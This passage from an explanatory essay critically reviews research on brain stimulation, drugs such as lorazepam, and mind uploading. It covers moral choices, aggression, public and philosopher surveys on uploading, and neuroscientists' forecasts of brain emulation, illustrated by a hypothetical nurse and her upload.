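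The students chose the more generous option 16% of the time with the fast current, 15% with the fake treatment and 14% with the slow current. Each student made about 104 relevant choices under each condition, so the fast current produced roughly one more generous choice per person than the fake treatment. These figures are hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' statement that altruism can be "substantially enhanced".

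The statistical evidence is also borderline. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only evidence in the predicted direction. This is defensible because they had predicted that the fast current would increase generosity, but both comparisons would have narrowly missed the usual threshold in a two-tailed test. They also did not record brain activity during the stimulation, so they could not confirm that the rhythms had synchronized.

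The experiment's strengths include using each student as their own comparison. The slow current also makes it less likely that just any current would have had the same effect. Hu and colleagues then fitted mathematical models to the choices, and the best model indicated that students gave more weight to their partner's payoff and had not just become more erratic. This matters because a device that made Ingrid's decisions more random might make her generous more often without making her care more about anybody.

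Other results on generosity are mixed. *Distinguishing the Roles of the Dorsomedial Prefrontal Cortex and Right Temporoparietal Junction* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of 107 adults in a similar game. Exciting an area in the middle of the prefrontal cortex made them more altruistic, but exciting the right temporoparietal junction did not. However, when Soutschek and Mattes pooled studies with 1,015 participants, stimulating the junction affected fairness and costly giving by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.60. This evidence is firmer than that from any of the dilemma experiments, though it still concerns small sums in a laboratory.

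### Anger and aggression

A device that made people less violent would be more useful than one that changed their judgments about the footbridge dilemma. *A Meta‐Analysis of the Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* (Denson, Choy and colleagues, 2025) combined 93 results from 25 experiments that compared real electrical stimulation with fake. Nearly all the experiments targeted parts of the prefrontal cortex involved in self-control and emotion. In many of them, someone provoked the volunteers, who then had a chance to retaliate. Denson and colleagues expected stimulation to reduce anger and aggression, but the average effect was practically zero (−0.03 standard deviations).

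The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.30 to 0.24. If scores on an aggression test had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best estimate would be that stimulation lowers the average score by 0.3 points, but the data would be compatible with anything from a 3-point fall to a 2.4-point rise. A large average benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small average benefit or harm remains possible.

A small benefit could still be worth having. Denson and colleagues cite an analysis in which psychological treatment reduced anger by 0.21 standard deviations and aggression by 0.10. Both figures lie inside the interval for stimulation, so these experiments cannot show that stimulation is worse than therapy, but they also provide no good evidence that it works.

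The individual experiments were too small to show much more. They averaged 46 people, and none had the 64 people per group needed for a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Their results ranged from a large fall in aggression to a very large rise. Leaving out the most extreme study moves the average to −0.11, which is still compatible with no effect. Smaller electrodes over the dorsolateral area seemed more effective, but Denson and colleagues compared many features of the experiments, so some were likely to look important by chance.

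Some people already want to use such methods on offenders. Tuck and Glenn (2021), in *Cultivating conscience*, argue that antisocial people know what is moral but do not feel it, so counselling will fail until something awakens the feeling. They propose compulsory "moral neurohabilitation" for some adolescents and young adults with severe conduct or personality disorders. One of their conditions is that the treatment has been proved effective, and the electrical stimulation that Denson and colleagues reviewed has not been. Even if it did reduce aggression, it might not make offenders care about their victims.

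### Stricter with oneself than with others

A drug acts throughout the brain, and a mistake in an upload's chemistry might too. The psychologist Molly Crockett and her colleagues have studied how drugs affect people's willingness to profit from electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm* (Martinez, Chou and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research on the same brain chemicals. Citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin, seems to make people more averse to causing harm. Drugs that boost dopamine seem to make people more averse to being harmed themselves, but less averse to harming others. That would fit the selfish behaviour of some Parkinson's patients who take such drugs, and the disease does not complicate the experimental results.

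Serotonin's moral effects seem mixed. Martinez and colleagues also cite research linking antidepressants to weaker empathy and blunted emotions. Someone taking an antidepressant might become less willing to hurt people but also less moved when others are hurt.

Martinez and colleagues tested lorazepam. Because it relieves anxiety, it is the closest match in these experiments to Ingrid's implant, though the implant reduces only her distress at other people's suffering. On separate days, 31 healthy people each took half a milligram of lorazepam and a placebo. Two hours after each dose, they read 15 dilemmas about harming one person to save several. For each dilemma, they said whether it would be permissible for other people to do the harm and whether it would be permissible to do it themselves.

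| "Permissible" answers | Placebo | Lorazepam |
|---|---|---|
| For other people | 51.0% | 52.5% |
| For oneself | 39.9% | 48.1% |

On the placebo, people were about 11 percentage points stricter with themselves than with others. Lorazepam reduced the gap to about 4 points, almost entirely by making people more lenient towards themselves. Martinez and colleagues conclude that the drug changes moral choice but not moral judgement.

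They use the word "choice" loosely, since both questions ask what is permissible and nobody acted. Still, the result suggests a plausible way for behaviour to get worse while principles stay the same. With her distress turned down, Ingrid might condemn a colleague for ignoring a patient in pain, yet feel that she could ignore one herself this once. The laboratory should therefore ask her upload both what a pharmacist ought to do and what it would do itself, and then observe its behaviour.

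The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The rise in leniency was about one extra "yes" per person in 15 dilemmas, and it does not match the paper's first experiment, in which 41 people answered similar dilemmas. In that experiment, lorazepam raised approval of direct physical harm from 33.6% to 40.3%, while approval of indirect harm fell from 63.9% to 48.3%, although chance could explain the fall. In the second experiment, the largest increase in leniency towards oneself was for indirect harm, from 44.0% to 60.7%. If the drug works by weakening the horror of hurting someone with one's own hands, it should have affected direct harm most in both experiments.

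Calming drugs can also differ in their effects on moral choices. Martinez and colleagues describe research in which propranolol, a heart drug that slows the pulse and reduces emotional arousal, made people less willing to sacrifice one person for several, while lorazepam made them more willing. Ingrid therefore could not assume that two settings that felt equally calm would affect her conduct in the same way.

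### Conscious control and daily life

In all of these experiments, the researchers changed the volunteers' brains for them. Neurofeedback comes closer to conscious control. Ingrid might lie in a scanner and watch a bar that rises with activity in a brain area associated with compassion. She could try different memories and thoughts until she learned to keep the bar high.

She might move the bar by thinking about anything exciting or by changing her breathing, so moving it would not prove that she had become more compassionate. A convincing trial would need a comparison group who made the same effort while watching a recording of somebody else's brain activity, because hours of trying to feel compassion might change people without help from the display. It would also have to test whether people who had seen the real display were kinder afterwards, when they no longer had a bar to watch.

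Neurofeedback would probably be harder to use carelessly than an implant. With an implant, Ingrid can turn down her distress in a second before a difficult shift, whereas neurofeedback takes repeated training, which gives her time to reconsider. A person who did not want to become kinder could also refuse to try.

Evidence about lasting change is scarce for every method. Jeurissen's pulses disrupted the brain for about half a second, Hu's students finished their task within an hour, and Martinez's volunteers answered their questions on the day they took the pill. None of these researchers checked how participants later treated their families or colleagues. A few of the experiments on aggression used 10 or 15 sessions of stimulation and asked participants, including patients with brain injuries or borderline personality disorder, about their usual temper. Denson and colleagues think repeated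 sessions may work better than single ones, but there are too few such trials to say.

A small effect could matter more if a device ran all day. If Ingrid chose between her own convenience and a patient's comfort 20 times in every shift, a change of one choice in a hundred would affect a patient about once a week. But her brain might adapt to a constant current, or the effect might grow as she became used to putting herself first. An hour-long experiment cannot show which would happen.

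## Surveys on uploading and on changing one's own traits

In an experiment, the researchers decide which part of the brain to alter, but Ingrid controls her own implant, so its effect on her morals depends partly on which of her traits she wants to change. The morals of the first uploads will also depend partly on who wants to be uploaded. Surveys are the main evidence on both questions, although people's answers about hypothetical technology may not predict what they would do if it existed.

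### Pills for better traits

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, report four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their social, emotional and mental abilities. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), they first asked people how fundamental each of 19 traits was to personal identity. Participants rated reflexes least fundamental, followed by rote memory and wakefulness. Self-control and relaxation were in the middle, and the top four were mood, self-confidence, empathy and, highest, kindness.

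People were most reluctant to take a pill to change the traits they considered most fundamental, and they most often mentioned authenticity as a concern. This fits the finding that moral changes did most to make dementia patients seem like different people to their families.

People who regard kindness as the core of who they are may leave it alone even when they can edit it. But these pills would have improved the trait, so people were declining to become kinder. This is a problem for Persson and Savulescu, who want people to accept treatments that strengthen altruism. People might be even more reluctant to take a pill that made them less kind, as Gandhi was to take his, but these studies tested only enhancement.

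Ingrid would probably say that her implant helped her relax or recover from upsetting shifts, and relaxation and emotional recovery both ranked well below kindness. People could therefore try to protect the traits they recognise as moral and still weaken them by adjusting something that seemed less important.

Advertising could make this easier. Riis and colleagues found that when a slogan presented a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people became more interested in the drug and no longer preferred to change less fundamental traits. A company could sell Ingrid's implant as a way to be the calm person she really is. Moral objections might not protect her either, since people who found an enhancement morally acceptable were much more likely to want it legalised but no more willing to take it themselves.

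Trying a change may also alter people's attitude to it. Mood was one of the four most fundamental traits, yet the German patient who had felt wonderful at 4 volts asked the next day to be a "little happier". Unlike the healthy people in the surveys, who had only imagined the effect, he was ill and had felt it.

### A scientist wakes up in a computer

Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, asked 952 people to judge a scientist who uploads himself. In the original story, he injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one at a time and copy the workings of each to a computer. The machines then shut down, his body falls limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated his conduct on 7-point scales, including whether it should be illegal.

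| Participants | Number | What differed between versions of the story |
|---|---|---|
| Americans recruited online | 268 | nothing |
| Visitors to a Finnish library | 160 | whether he moved to a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain |
| Visitors to the same library | 221 | whether his heart stopped, and whether the story described how he felt afterwards |
| Finnish students, online | 303 | nothing |

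None of these differences detectably affected people's judgements. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that objectors oppose the transfer itself, wherever the mind ends up. However, only about 40 people read each version of the story in the second study, so a modest preference for computers over chimpanzees could have gone unnoticed.

Readers' attitudes made more difference. In all four studies, science fiction fans approved more, while people who attached moral importance to purity, for instance by valuing chastity, approved less. The last two studies also measured sexual disgust, such as discomfort at hearing strangers have sex, and people who felt it more strongly were more likely to condemn the scientist. Sensitivity to germs and dirt had no such effect, so readers were probably not reacting to the machines as if to an infection.

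Among the students, approval rose by 0.21 points for each extra point on the science fiction scale. It fell by 0.14 for each point on the purity scale and by 0.17 for each point of sexual disgust. Two students who were three points apart on all three scales, with every difference pushing the same way, would therefore differ in approval by about 1.6 points on average:

3 × (0.21 + 0.14 + 0.17) = 1.56

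This is a noticeable difference, but the three scales together explained only 9% of the variation among students. Disgust also helps to explain who objects, but the findings don't show that most people recoil from uploading. Participants' average ratings of how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions were ranged from only 2.7 to 2.9 out of 7.

Laakasuo and colleagues think books and films make uploading more acceptable by making it familiar. Alternatively, people who already like such ideas may choose to read science fiction. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving randomly chosen people stories about uploads to read, but the studies measured only existing tastes.

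The paper concludes that people do not see uploading as a way of dying, because those who condemned suicide approved of uploading more. This conclusion is doubtful, because the paper also says that higher scores on its suicide questionnaire indicate greater acceptance of suicide. If that description is correct, people who accepted suicide approved of uploading more, which is the opposite of the reported result. People who were anxious about death also approved slightly more, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included sexual disgust.

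All these answers concern whether the scientist did wrong. Someone could admire him and still refuse to be uploaded, and public disapproval would not make the uploaded mind less honest than he was.

### Who would volunteer

Some writers on AI safety fear that uploading would appeal most to callous people who want power over others. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, tested this with 1,007 English-speaking adults, who read a similar story and completed a personality questionnaire. Approval of the scientist correlated at 0.18 with Machiavellianism, a calculating and manipulative pursuit of one's own interests. People who score highly agree with statements such as "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way".

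The finding is less secure than the paper's abstract suggests. Before collecting their data, the researchers predicted a link with psychopathy, but it was weak and did not hold when they changed their statistical model. They then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, so the Machiavellianism result is exploratory and needs an independent test.

The correlation of 0.18 between Machiavellianism and approval of uploading is weak, but it would matter more if only the keenest people became uploads. If both traits followed bell curves and the volunteers were the 1% of people who approved most, their approval would average about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. Their Machiavellianism would then average 0.18 × 2.67, or about 0.48 standard deviations above the mean. About 12% of them would be as manipulative as the top 5% of the general population. The same calculation works for two other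 traits in the study.

| Trait | Correlation with approval | The average volunteer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.18 | higher than about 68% of people |
| Willingness to harm one person to save several | 0.26 | higher than about 76% |
| Sexual disgust | −0.32 | lower than about 80% |

The differences in the last two rows are larger, and they complicate any test of an upload's morals. An upload that would shoot the dying crewman might be a perfect copy of the sort of person who volunteers, which is another reason to compare it with that person's own earlier answers. If easily disgusted people chose not to upload, uploads as a group would have less of the disgust that is part of humanity's moral heritage, even if every copy were flawless. This would be the kind of selection that favoured Viktor, but it would begin before any minds were copied.

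Approving of a fictional scientist is very different from volunteering, which would involve cost, risk and perhaps the destruction of one's brain. A laboratory could also turn manipulative people away, though it would need better evidence than a questionnaire, since they might lie. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* reports that Prolific users show less moral concern for AI than a nationally representative sample of Americans, so their views on uploads may also be atypical.

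People interested in cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, are more likely to be among the first volunteers for uploading. In Cryosphere Press's *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. They chose to answer a survey about cryonics, so the figure is weak evidence about the public, but it suggests some people would not see destructive uploading as a sacrifice.

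Thornton, Lang and colleagues found in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* that awareness of the idea had hardly changed over the last few years, but favourable views had become more common. They used a website that told the stories of two fictional uploads to help people connect with the subject. Sympathetic characters might make uploading more attractive, much as the slogans did for the imaginary pills.

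### Survival or death

Professional philosophers are more sceptical than the cryonics respondents. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives philosophers' answers to a large 2020 survey. Some philosophers chose "other" or more than one answer, so the figures do not add up to 100%.

| Case | Survival | Death | Philosophers answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A digital emulation replaces the brain | 27% | 54% | 1,016 |
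| A teletransporter rebuilds the person from new matter | 35% | 40% | 1,575 |

Someone who steps out of the teletransporter has a living brain, so there is no special reason to doubt that they are conscious. The higher figure for death in the uploading case may therefore reflect doubts about whether a computer could be conscious, although fewer philosophers answered the uploading question and the two groups may have differed. In the same survey, 33% accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness. Asked whether some future AI systems would be conscious, 39% were inclined to say yes and 27% to say no.

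A philosopher who answers "death" might mean that Ingrid's upload would be somebody else, who could still have her entire conscience, or that it would be nobody at all and have none of the feelings that went with her morality. The published percentages do not separate these two views, and even a large majority for either would only show what philosophers believe.

### What neuroscientists expect

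Neuroscientists can better judge whether a preserved brain contains enough information to make a copy. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them, including 33 who had published on the physical basis of memory. Of the full sample, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of their synapses. The respondents agreed much less about which details someone would have to measure to read a memory.

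The researchers also asked how likely it was that a laboratory animal's brain, preserved under ideal conditions with chemical fixatives and deep cooling, would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. The median estimate was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The specialists' median was 30%, against 50% for the others, but there were so few specialists that the difference could easily be due to chance.

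Respondents gave a median estimate of 40% for the chance that scientists could make a whole-brain emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour, if they had the preserved brain and general knowledge of the species' neurons. The median rose to 62% if they had also recorded the activity of the animal's brain cells during its life. Ingrid's laboratory was therefore wise to record her brain before she died.

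The median neuroscientist surveyed gave a 50% chance that the first emulation of a roundworm would exist by about 2045, of a mouse by 2065 and of a human by 2125. For a human, the median estimates were a 10% chance by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200. The most optimistic predictions from people who work on emulation are much earlier. The neuroscientists answered in the autumn of 2024 and may not have allowed for how much AI could speed up the work.

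Of the neuroscientists the researchers reached, only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the others replied. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that uploading enthusiasts were overrepresented among those who replied. Some respondents described their answers as little better than guesses, and one used the phrase "wild speculation".

The questions were also about memory, so a neuroscientist who was confident that an upload would remember the stolen morphine could still doubt that it would feel guilty about reporting Ingrid's friend.

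### What the public thinks uploads deserve

The American public may be fairly sympathetic to uploads. Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024) report nationally representative surveys of 3,500 people in 2021 and 2023, which asked how much moral concern people felt for 11 types of AI. People felt the most concern for exact digital copies of human brains, which averaged 3.43 out of 5 in 2023, up from 3.33 in 2021 (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*).

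People were less accepting of hybrids. In the 2021 survey, 63% of American adults supported a ban on AI-enhanced humans and 65% a ban on robot-human hybrids. Some supporters may have pictured cyborgs from films rather than hospital patients with electrodes, and might have answered differently about Ingrid. Others may have wanted to prevent such beings from existing without wishing harm to those who already did.

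People might therefore care about Ingrid's upload but want to outlaw her implant. Their concern for uploads might also be weaker than it looks, because survey respondents, unlike the hospital's director, would not have to pay to keep the upload running.
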